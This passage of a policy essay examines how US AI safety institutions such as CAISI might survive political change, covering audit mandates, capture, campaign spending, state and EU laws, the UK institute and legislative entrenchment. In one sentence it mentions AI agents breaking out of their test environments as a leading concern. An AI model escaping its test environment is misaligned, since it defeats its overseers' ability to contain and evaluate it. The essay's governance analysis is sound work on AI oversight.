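Universities gain research money, jobs for their graduates and access to test data. Carnegie Mellon signed the July letter, and two months later NIST awarded it $6 million for a centre on AI measurement, which gave it a stronger reason to keep supporting the institute. Academics who want to check or build on CAISI's results have less reason to defend it while it keeps its model assessments secret.

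No union signed either letter. Some unions do support AI safety laws. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, for example, urged Governor Newsom to sign California's SB 1047 in 2024. But CAISI's tests for hacking and weapons risks do little for workers who fear losing their jobs to AI. Unions would have more reason to defend a body that also studied AI's effects on employment.

### Auditors and insurers

A law that required independent audits could create defenders for AI safety institutions, which have few today. Suppose Congress requires fifteen developers to each buy a yearly safety audit for $5 million. Audit firms would share $75 million a year, and would hire and train specialists to do the work. If a later president proposed repeal, the harm that the audits prevented would still be invisible, but these firms would know how much income they stood to lose and whom to blame.

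Pierson expects feedback to matter most where interest groups are not yet well established, because a small early advantage tends to grow. AI auditing is at that stage. BABL AI, which audits algorithms, signed the July letter, and Trustible, which sells software for managing AI risks, signed both letters. State audit laws may expand this market before Congress acts.

Financial auditing offers a partial precedent. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to have outside auditors check their internal financial controls. When Congress considered a permanent exemption for small companies, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditing firms, opposed it. Congress granted the exemption anyway in 2010 but kept the requirement for larger companies.

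Auditors would have a reason to defend the audit requirement, but not necessarily CAISI, because they might prefer a weak CAISI that seldom checked their work. Congress could give them a reason to defend CAISI too by having it license auditors, as the draft Great American AI Act proposed, provided that the licences expired every few years. If licences never expired, established auditors might welcome it if CAISI stopped issuing them, because that would keep out competitors.

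Insurers have defended a safety rule before, when State Farm, a large car insurer, brought the airbag case that the Supreme Court decided in 1983. An insurer that covers AI accidents would gain from independent tests, which would help it set prices. But no insurer signed either letter, and insurers can avoid the risk by refusing to cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers that use them have much less reason to care whether CAISI survives.

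### Capture by the defenders

An institution that relies on the companies it oversees may end up serving their interests, an outcome political scientists call capture. Pierson notes that policies often come to depend on information and skilled staff that an industry controls, which makes it easier for the industry to get what it wants. CAISI is exposed to this risk because developers give it access to their models voluntarily and it has recruited some of their former employees.

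An industry may protect a regulator because the regulator is weak. In 1892, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for government supervision while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal." The Commission later gained much stronger powers and lasted until 1995.

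A captured AI institute could similarly keep its legal existence, staff and budget but stop doing its job. There is no clear public evidence that a company has changed one of CAISI's findings, but outsiders could hardly tell if one had, since CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments. Publishing them would be an easy safeguard, because researchers and rival companies could compare CAISI's results with their own. Defenders with different interests would also help, since an insurer, for example, wants an accurate result even when the developer would prefer a favourable one.

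### Campaign money in 2026

The state laws on frontier AI quickly produced negative feedback. Leading the Future began the 2026 campaign with $140 million in commitments. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, who was running in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. NDTV Profit reports that the network spent $8 million against him. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter regulation, spent $15 million to support him, but he lost in June.

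His defeat mobilized the other side in turn. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million, and in October Conway said he would not donate again.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

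These success rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The cryptocurrency industry's main network did the same, winning all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The two AI networks largely stayed out of general elections, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. AI committees spent only 5 percent of their direct spending on contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The general-election candidate they backed most heavily, Republican Darline Graham, lost a Senate race in South Carolina (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

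Helping a candidate win does not guarantee their support afterwards. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Public First can be more confident about some of the winners it backed, because Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel led the work on AI laws in California and Colorado. But Public First is partly funded by the AI company Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, and a campaign for regulation that depends on one developer could weaken if that developer's interests changed.

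After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, stressed the Senate's sixty-vote threshold, which lets forty-one senators block a bill to strengthen CAISI. The same threshold makes it harder for the industry to get Congress to preempt state laws.

### What voters are worried about

An NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit found that two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring report a poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That figure does not separate AI from data centres, and neither issue necessarily decided the election. CBS News (2026) attributes the Democrats' victory mainly to the economy and to voters' rejection of Trump's policies.

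Opposition to data centres is easier to document. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building a data centre in their community. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had campaigned against data centres.

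The reasons people give for opposing data centres have little to do with testing AI models. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed a local data centre, including 52 percent of Republicans. When asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

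Arnold's two conditions help explain why data centres have met so much opposition. Residents can see and hear a data centre, and they can find out which officials approved it. They can also act against it directly, and voters passed 40 of the 41 ballot measures the researchers counted. Voters have no comparable way to respond to an averted cyberattack.

Politicians who want to respond to fears about AI itself can choose among several institutions:

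| Proposal | Who would act |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | NIST, which would lead the testing of models |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a dangerous model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary, who could order a shutdown |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, which would review models before deployment |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency |

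A senator could back any of these and tell voters he had acted on AI. Voters who want more safeguards therefore have no particular reason to punish him for letting CAISI decline.

CAISI's most likely allies are in Congress. The House science committee oversees NIST, so it would lose influence if model testing moved to Homeland Security. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members have joined a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on them. CAISI could supply the technical advice the caucus will need, if the administration let it.

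CAISI could also seek wider support by doing work that people notice, such as helping hospitals and schools recover from attacks by AI agents. But on its present budget, this would take testers away from work on rarer and more serious dangers.

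## Holds outside the federal government: standards bodies, US states, the EU and the UK

A safety practice that states, foreign governments or companies have adopted can continue after CAISI and its allies in Congress lose interest in it. A president has much less control over these outsiders than over a federal agency, although they may drop the practice for their own reasons.

### How a technical standard outlives a government

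In March 1905, a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted boiler safety rules, other states adopted different ones, and manufacturers had to satisfy them all. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private association, published a common code in 1915, and most states have since written it into law. The society revises the code every two years and still owns it, so no president can withdraw it.

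Contracts can make a government's voluntary standard binding. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 recommends ways to protect sensitive government information on company computers, and the Defense Department requires its contractors to follow it. In May 2024, when NIST was about to publish a third revision, the department told contractors to keep using the second to give them more time to prepare.

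Switching costs also keep standards in use. Suppose a bank requires its 200 software suppliers to hold a certificate for one AI standard. To switch standards, the bank must amend 200 contracts, and each supplier must rewrite its procedures and pay for a new audit. If that costs each supplier $50,000, the total is $10 million. If the bank thinks the new standard is only slightly better, it will probably keep the old one, so a mediocre standard can also last a long time.

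Federal regulations that cite a standard must name a particular edition, so a later revision has no effect on them until the agency issues a new rule. Several state AI laws instead cite the latest version, so whoever revises the standard can change which conduct the law rewards.

### NIST's framework under two presidents

NIST published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. According to the framework, NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organizations. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital buying a diagnostic system, for example, would decide who is responsible for it, work out whom it could harm, test for those harms, and act on the results.

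Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to a note now at the top of the framework's web version. NIST would have to change at least the recommendation that organizations prioritize diversity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risks, but the instruction did not affect most of the framework. More than a year later, NIST was still revising it, and companies were still using the 2023 edition. In April 2026, NIST also proposed a supplement for operators of critical infrastructure.

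The framework has support well beyond the administration that published it. Texas's Republican legislature cited the framework's supplement on generative AI in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. Under that law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with the most recent version of the supplement or with another recognised framework.

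Because the Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's framework, NIST could change what companies must do to use this defence without a vote in Texas. Citing the 2024 edition would have prevented that, but the text would slowly have gone out of date. The law partly solves the problem by allowing other frameworks, since a company could turn to an international standard if NIST's became useless.

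A citation also lasts only as long as the law that contains it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act named NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as guides to the risk management it required. The legislature postponed the Act in 2025, before companies had to comply.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the late European standards

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI, in December 2023. To comply, an organization must assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit its own work and correct failures. Independent auditors can certify compliance. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. Companies including Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have obtained one for some of their services.

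ISO/IEC 42001 does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify which tests an AI model must pass, so a certified company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. The standard makes only management habits durable, and these would help a government that later wanted to impose stricter duties but could not replace those duties.

EU legislators write general requirements into law and leave much of the technical detail to private standards bodies. If the European Commission accepts a resulting standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonized standard. A company that follows the standard is legally presumed to have met the requirements it covers.

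In May 2023, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. They could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because it focuses on how an organization manages its own risks and objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The committees therefore had to write separate standards, including one for quality management.

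| | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | European harmonized standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | US government | Two international bodies | CEN and CENELEC |
| Who can change it | NIST, on the administration's instructions | National members, by vote | Members of the two bodies, though the Commission decides whether to cite the result |
| Legal effect | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it | Voluntary, but following one creates a presumption of compliance |
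| Main weakness | Political revision | Sets procedures rather than safety levels | Duties that depend on it may have to wait |

### What three state laws make durable

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models. All three apply mainly to a few large developers, but they would have different lasting effects if enforcement weakened.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks that explains how they use national and international standards. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, so violations could go unpunished if the attorney general doesn't act. But published plans would remain available to researchers,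 journalists and investors. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, and lets them sue the company themselves if it retaliates.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, has similar publication duties and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, an established regulator of banks and insurers, and requires the office to publish annual reports. The law is more adaptable than California's because the department can update many of the details by rule. It also depends more on officials, since a later superintendent could neglect the office.

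Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors would examine the large developers even if the state had few experts of its own, and they would gain a business reason to defend the law. But until the audits begin, nobody has income to lose if they are postponed.

The three laws also reduce the effect of repealing any one of them, especially where their requirements overlap. If California repealed SB 53, a developer would still have to publish a safety plan for New York and Illinois, and Californians could read it. But if Illinois dropped its audit requirement, neither of the other two laws would replace it.

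More states may follow. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats gained six governorships in November 2026, bringing their total to 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Many of their candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance, but it is less clear how many will take up frontier AI safety.

### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it objected to. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission to consider federal standards or policies that might override state requirements.

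The order did not cancel any state law. The Constitution ranks itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law, so they can displace it, which is called preemption. A president's instruction to agencies is none of these. An agency's rule can preempt state law, but only if the agency acts within the power Congress gave it.

The FCC has already tested that limit. When it gave up most of its authority over broadband providers in 2017, it also tried to stop states from passing their own net neutrality rules, which prevent providers from favouring some websites over others. A federal appeals court struck down the blanket ban on state rules in 2019, because an agency that said it lacked the power to regulate could not use that power to stop the states. California then enforced its own law. The FCC would have an even weaker claim to authority over AI developers, since Congress set it up to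 regulate communications.

The Justice Department also needs a legal ground for its lawsuits. It could argue that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states, but the Supreme Court made that harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, even though farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. A developer based in Texas could make much the same complaint about SB 53.

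Federal funding gives the president more leverage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the order directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. Congress created the programme in 2021 to extend internet access, so states can argue that Congress never authorized a condition about AI. But even a legally weak threat may work if a governor would rather drop a bill than risk the money while a court decides.

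### What Congress could do to state laws

Congress can preempt state AI laws but has found this difficult. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to put preemption into the defence bill for fiscal 2026 also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

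The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 was narrower, with a three-year preemption that left states free to regulate how people use AI. Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, which found that the draft appears to draw on those laws. A federal statute could therefore keep the states' ideas while displacing their laws.

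But the draft's federal duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, and the state laws would probably be suspended rather than abolished. There is a precedent in bankruptcy law. A federal act of 1867 displaced the states' insolvency laws until Congress repealed it in 1878. The Supreme Court held in 1886 that Louisiana's law had come back into effect without a new vote.

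If Congress had passed the draft at the start of 2027, Illinois could not have required its first audits in 2028, although federal law would have required audits twice a year. If the federal law then expired in 2030, Illinois could begin requiring annual audits, provided it had kept its law and still had officials who could enforce it. Many of those officials might have left during the three years of inactivity.

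The draft was later split so that separate committees could consider its parts. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House science committee approved eleven bills, while the safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act. As of mid-September, none of the bills had reached the House floor, and Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

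The federal minimum in Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act is important for durability because stricter state laws would still apply if a future Congress repealed it. If federal law set a maximum instead, opponents could weaken protection across the country by changing one statute. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standard would also reduce the risk of weaker protection, because a president who stopped federal enforcement could not order the states to stop.

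### The EU AI Act: amended before it fully applied

The EU AI Act should be harder to undo than any of these laws. It binds all 27 member states, so no national election can remove it. Normally, only the European Commission can propose an amendment. The European Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must then approve it.

Part of the Act has held. Developers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks, have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

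Another part of the Act did not take effect on schedule. It imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to December 2027. It also gave AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, an extra year, until August 2028. The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025, so the EU took about eight months to amend an Act it had spent three years negotiating.

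The missing standards help explain the speed. If legislators had done nothing, companies would have had to meet broad requirements without the technical detail meant to explain them. Several member states had also been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. Supporters of the Act therefore had a practical reason to accept a delay, and the August deadline put pressure on them to agree quickly. Veto points usually favour whoever wants to keep the current law, but in this case keeping it meant letting unpopular new duties begin.

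The politics had changed too. The European elections of June 2024 moved Parliament to the right. That September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, argued in a report that heavy regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies. The need for three institutions to agree protects a law only if at least one of them wants to protect it, and the Commission, which had written the original proposal for the Act, then proposed the postponement itself.

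Timing also weakened support for the high-risk duties. No job applicant had yet used the new protections, so nobody would miss them. Some companies had spent money preparing early, but most gained from the delay. The general-purpose duties were in a stronger position because they applied to far fewer companies, and developers could comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025 instead of waiting for harmonized standards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others had signed the code and had been working under the duties for months by the time legislators negotiated the Omnibus.

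A legislature that wants a binding AI law to last should therefore start some of its duties quickly and include a workable interim way to comply in case the standards are late. Delay is easier to obtain than repeal because the law's supporters can believe they have given up nothing permanent. If the European standards are late again in 2027, the same argument can be used to justify another postponement.

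### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's institute had much weaker legal protection but lost much less. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the department responsible for science and technology. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in the July 2024 general election. Because the institute had no founding statute, the new government could have closed it without a vote.

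Labour kept the UK's AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It still tests unreleased models, though it has never had the power to demand access to them. Labour had planned to give it a statutory basis but had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026.

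A change of mission can be dangerous for a public body. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) studied 142 independent US agencies between 1933 and 2011 and found that those that changed their missions before Congress changed their legal instructions were more likely to close. The British institute, however, changed its mission at Kyle's direction. The study found that adapting to what the government wanted was safer than changing unprompted, although it looked at legislation rather than ministers' instructions.

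### Statutes and survival in a parliamentary system

Moe and Caldwell would not expect a statute to have made much difference to the institute. Altintas and Marin (2004) summarise their reasoning in *Design and Timing in Bureaucratic Reform in Presidential vs Parliamentary System*. In Britain, a party with a disciplined majority in the Commons controls both the government and legislation, which the House of Lords can usually only delay. Politicians who want a policy to last therefore have to rely more on reputation or on winning over potential opponents.

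Altintas and Marin add that this applies less well to coalition governments, because each partner can block a change. The EU is more like these systems than like Britain, yet its many veto points did not stop the Omnibus.

If British statutes bind so weakly, we might expect new governments to often close agencies their opponents created. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, tested this on 723 British public bodies that operated at some distance from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Of these, 420 closed, typically after about ten years. Greasley and Hanretty used budget speeches to place each government on a left-right scale, then measured how far the current government was from the one that created each body.

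| Comparison | Estimated difference in the yearly risk of closure |
|---|---|
| Greater ideological distance from the founding government (one standard deviation) | 0.1% higher, but anywhere from 11% lower to 12% higher is plausible |
| Regulators, compared with bodies that represent groups such as consumers | 50% lower |
| Bodies that provide expertise, compared with the same group | 24% lower, though chance could explain this |
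| Executive bodies and non-ministerial departments, compared with advisory bodies | 46% lower |

Ideological distance had almost no effect, contrary to what the researchers expected. They suggest that governments may spare their opponents' agencies in the hope that the other side will do the same, and that agencies may follow a new government's wishes closely enough to make closure unnecessary. The AI Security Institute fits the second explanation well.

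A regulator's reputation may also protect it, because a government that closes it looks less committed to the rules. For example, the government elected in 2010 considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency, which was created after a series of food scares, according to press reports. The agency survived but lost responsibility for food labelling and authenticity. A few years later, horse meat was found in products sold as beef, and the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes. A government that weakens an AI regulator could face similar blame after an accident, but too late to prevent the harm.

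The study's main result deserves some caution because Britain changed its governing party only once between 1985 and 2008, when Labour won in 1997. Two years after the data end, a Conservative-led coalition announced that it would abolish 192 public bodies. Parliament then passed a law that let ministers close many statutory bodies by order, with Parliament's approval but without a separate act for each. Moe and Caldwell's account fits that episode better than the study's result does.

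Greasley and Hanretty also left out executive agencies, which carry out government work under closer ministerial control. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015) studied how those agencies fared between 1989 and 2012, and their findings are less reassuring. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those with a lot of press coverage. Missing performance targets did not make an agency more likely to be closed, and the replacements performed no better.

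The AI Security Institute belongs to neither group, but its position inside a department is closer to an executive agency's. Good test results might therefore do little to protect it from a minister who wanted a new project. James and colleagues found that agencies less dependent on government funding were somewhat safer, but the institute gets its money through its department. A statute would not stop a future British government from closing the institute, but it could give the institute power to demand access to models in the meantime.

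## Speed against durability: when to act by order and when to legislate

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute without waiting for a statute, and a new governing party kept it. An American president can do the same by executive order, but with less assurance that a successor will keep the institute. A statute would probably last longer, but Congress may never pass one.

### A simple model

One way to compare the two routes is to estimate how many years of work each would yield over a planning period of *T* years. Let *d* be the delay in years before the body starts work, *h* the yearly risk of losing it after that, and *q* the chance that the government creates it at all. If the risk is constant, a body that opened at time *d* is still working at a later time *t* with probability e^(−h(t−d)). Adding up those probabilities from *d* to *T* and multiplying by *q* gives:

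expected working years = q(1 − e^(−h(T−d))) / h

The answer is zero if the planning period ends before the body opens. The values below are invented to show how the parts interact and are not estimates for CAISI or any bill.

| | Executive order | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Delay (*d*) | 0.5 years | 3 years |
| Yearly risk of loss (*h*) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Chance of creation (*q*) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Expected working years over 3 years | 2.1 | 0 |
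| Expected working years over 12 years | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Expected working years over 40 years | 6.6 | 6.7 |

Over the 12-year period, a statute that was certain to pass would yield 7.2 working years, compared with 5.5 for the order. With a 40 percent chance of passing, the statute would yield only 2.9 on average. It yields more working years than the order only if its chance of passing exceeds about 76 percent.

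The comparison also depends on how risky the order is. A yearly risk of 0.15 means a 45 percent chance of losing the body within four years. That is far above the average order's 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next presidential term, although the model also counts a hollowed-out body as lost. If the yearly risk were above about 0.34, the statute would be the better choice despite its poor odds of passing. An order that the opposing party had promised to revoke might well be that risky. But if a statute lowered the risk by 46 percent rather than two thirds, as Lewis estimated for federal agencies, it would need an 86 percent chance of passing.

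The model leaves out the timing of risk, which is concentrated around changes of president, so an order signed in the first year of a term has better prospects than one signed in the last. It also leaves out results that outlast the body, such as repaired software. It counts every year equally, although early years may be worth more while AI is changing quickly. Finally, it doesn't account for the powers that a statute can grant and an order can't. If a year with the legal power to demand test results were worth two years of voluntary testing, the statute's 2.9 would become 5.8 and exceed the order's figure.

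The comparison also omits the option of using both routes. Suppose a president signs the order while Congress works on the statute. The order yields 2.1 working years in the first three. After that, there is a 40 percent chance that the statute takes over and yields 7.2 more, and a 60 percent chance that the order continues alone and yields 3.4 more. The expected total is about 7.0 years, more than either route offers by itself. This assumes that the order doesn't change the chance of a statute, and that the statute could restart the body if a president had closed it.

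### Bodies that began without a statute

President Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States by executive order in May 1975, when oil-exporting countries were buying American assets. The committee, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, could study foreign investments but not stop them. In 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu had tried to buy the chipmaker Fairchild, Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security. President Reagan delegated the reviews to the committee.

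Congress wrote the committee itself into statute only in 2007, a year after a public outcry over its decision to clear a Dubai company's takeover of operations at several American ports. By 2007 the committee had lasted 32 years and survived four changes of party in the White House. It cost little, and from 1988 it gave each president a convenient way to use a statutory power. Foreign investors also valued its approval, because the government was unlikely to undo a deal the committee had cleared.

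The EPA acquired statutory duties much sooner. President Nixon assembled it from parts of existing departments under a reorganization plan in 1970. The agency opened on 2 December, and on 31 December Nixon signed the Clean Air Act amendments, which required it to set and enforce limits on pollution. Congress has never passed a general statute to establish the EPA, although in 1984 it ratified all earlier reorganization plans.

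The EPA survived later administrations partly because statutes gave it specific duties and people cared whether it performed them. Reagan's first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, sharply cut the agency's budget and staff. Congressional investigations helped force her out in 1983, and Reagan brought back William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head.

White House review of regulations still rests mainly on executive orders. Congress created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in 1980 to limit federal paperwork, but the office's general power to review rules came from an order Reagan signed in February 1981. Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with a narrower one. Later presidents of both parties amended his version and kept central review, and in February 2025 Trump extended it to independent commissions. The review can last without outside supporters because it helps every new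 president control the agencies.

These cases suggest that AI safety work set up by order is more likely to last if it is useful to the president. Any president benefits from early warning that a model can break into computer networks, so secret testing of the kind that the June 2026 order set up may last without a statute. Publishing unwelcome results helps researchers and the public more than it helps the president, so a duty to publish needs a statute more than the testing does.

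### Whether an order takes the pressure off Congress

If an order works well enough, legislators might decide they don't need to act. The investment committee's early history supports this worry. The Ford administration created it largely to dissuade Congress from passing tighter restrictions, and Congress didn't give the president power to block takeovers until thirteen years later. Regulatory review offers weaker support. In 2011 and 2017 the House passed bills to write much of the cost-benefit analysis behind it into statute, but the Senate passed neither. Presidents already had the review they wanted, though many senators also opposed the bills because of how they would have affected regulation.

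The EPA is a counterexample, since Congress gave it major new duties within a month of its opening. The bills to codify CAISI also came after the executive branch had created it, so their sponsors had a concrete record to defend. Even an order that provokes opposition can prompt Congress to start work on legislation. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that after Trump signed his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Republican legislators worked with the administration on a legislative framework.

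The June 2026 order did not end interest in a safety law. Three months later, Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a bipartisan bill with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. An Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely prompted the bill.

These cases don't show what Congress would have done without the order, but they suggest that events affect the timing of legislation more than orders do. A proposed takeover prompted the 1988 law on foreign investment, and the ports dispute prompted the one in 2007. Such chances to legislate can pass quickly. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote in mid-September that the chance to act before the midterm elections had almost gone. A body that already exists gives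 legislators something to build on while they are paying attention.

On the model's invented values, the order would be worth signing even if it removed every chance of a statute, because it would still yield 5.5 expected years, compared with 2.9 without it. If a statute had a 90 percent chance of passing, the expected total without an order would rise to 6.5 years. The order would then do net harm only if it reduced that chance below about 27 percent. A president therefore has reason to hold back only when Congress is close to agreement and the order would seriously disrupt it.

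### The case against making a body last

Establishing a body by statute makes it harder to correct as well as harder to remove. If Congress had legislated in 2023, it might have fixed a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and written little about AI agents that break out of their test environments, which became a leading concern in 2026. An order or a departmental decision lets officials try a design and change it before Congress writes it into law.

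The more basic objection is democratic, because voters elect a new government to make new decisions and a durable institution limits what that government can do. Under a long-standing principle of American constitutional law, one legislature may not bind its successors. Congress can therefore create CAISI by statute, but it cannot bar a later Congress from repealing that statute.

In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue for abandoning the principle that one legislature may not bind its successors. They use "entrenchment" narrowly, for statutes or legislative rules that bind a later legislature acting in the same form. Their example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the two-thirds requirement itself. In their view, nothing in the Constitution forbids such a law, as long as it respects the Constitution's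 other limits.

They give several reasons why a legislature might want this power. A government can borrow more cheaply if lenders know its successors cannot easily refuse to pay. Legislators can settle a dispute and turn to other business, and people can plan around a law they expect to last. The first reason could apply to AI testing, because a developer might share an unreleased model more readily if it trusted that a later government could not misuse the access.

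Posner and Vermeule reply to the objection that entrenchment thwarts later majorities by arguing that ordinary laws do so too. Suppose a legislature replaces a park's smooth concrete paths with gravel instead of banning bicycles. A later majority that wants cycling must pay to repave the paths, and may decide that this is too expensive. Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to allow the gravel but forbid the two-thirds rule. One possible reason is that gravel may have other uses, whereas the voting rule only obstructs later majorities, but they doubt that this justifies the distinction.

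In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, such as a rule against repeal, from functional entrenchment, in which politicians protect a policy by changing the politics around it. For example, they can strengthen the policy's allies or move decisions to a sympathetic agency. Courts and legal scholars condemn formal entrenchment and mostly ignore the functional kind, although either can lock in a good policy or a bad one.

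Levinson and Sachs also warn that a ban on formal entrenchment can push politicians towards functional methods that make policy worse. A carbon tax may be a better climate policy than tradable pollution permits, but companies that have bought permits will fight to keep the system. Legislators who want their climate policy to last may therefore choose the permits. Levinson and Sachs think society might do better to let Congress formally entrench the tax.

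AI legislation carries the same risk. Mandatory private audits would create firms with a financial reason to defend the requirement, but this is not evidence that private auditors would be better than government testers at finding dangerous models. Congress should require audits only if they are likely to improve safety, and treat these firms' political support as a secondary benefit.

A later Congress could repeal an ordinary statute for CAISI by the same procedure that passed it, so the statute would not be entrenched in Posner and Vermeule's sense. But the Senate's sixty-vote threshold and the president's veto would often let a minority preserve it. Levinson and Sachs cite an estimate that a policy change supported by three quarters of Americans has only a 39 percent chance of becoming law. This strengthens the case against adding more obstacles to repeal. The existing obstacles also block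 new laws, so the absence of an AI safety law is poor evidence that voters don't want one.

Two common defences of constitutional entrenchment offer a rough test of when durability is fair to later majorities. The first is that constitutional rules need unusually broad support to pass, and the second is that many of them settle how the government makes decisions rather than what it decides. Levinson and Sachs point out that some ordinary statutes also meet these conditions. A bill that won sixty votes in the Senate and required the government to test models and publish the results would come fairly close, because later majorities could still decide what to do about a dangerous model. A permanent power to stop a model's release would need a stronger justification, since the official who held it would make that decision in place of later majorities.

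### Sunset and review clauses

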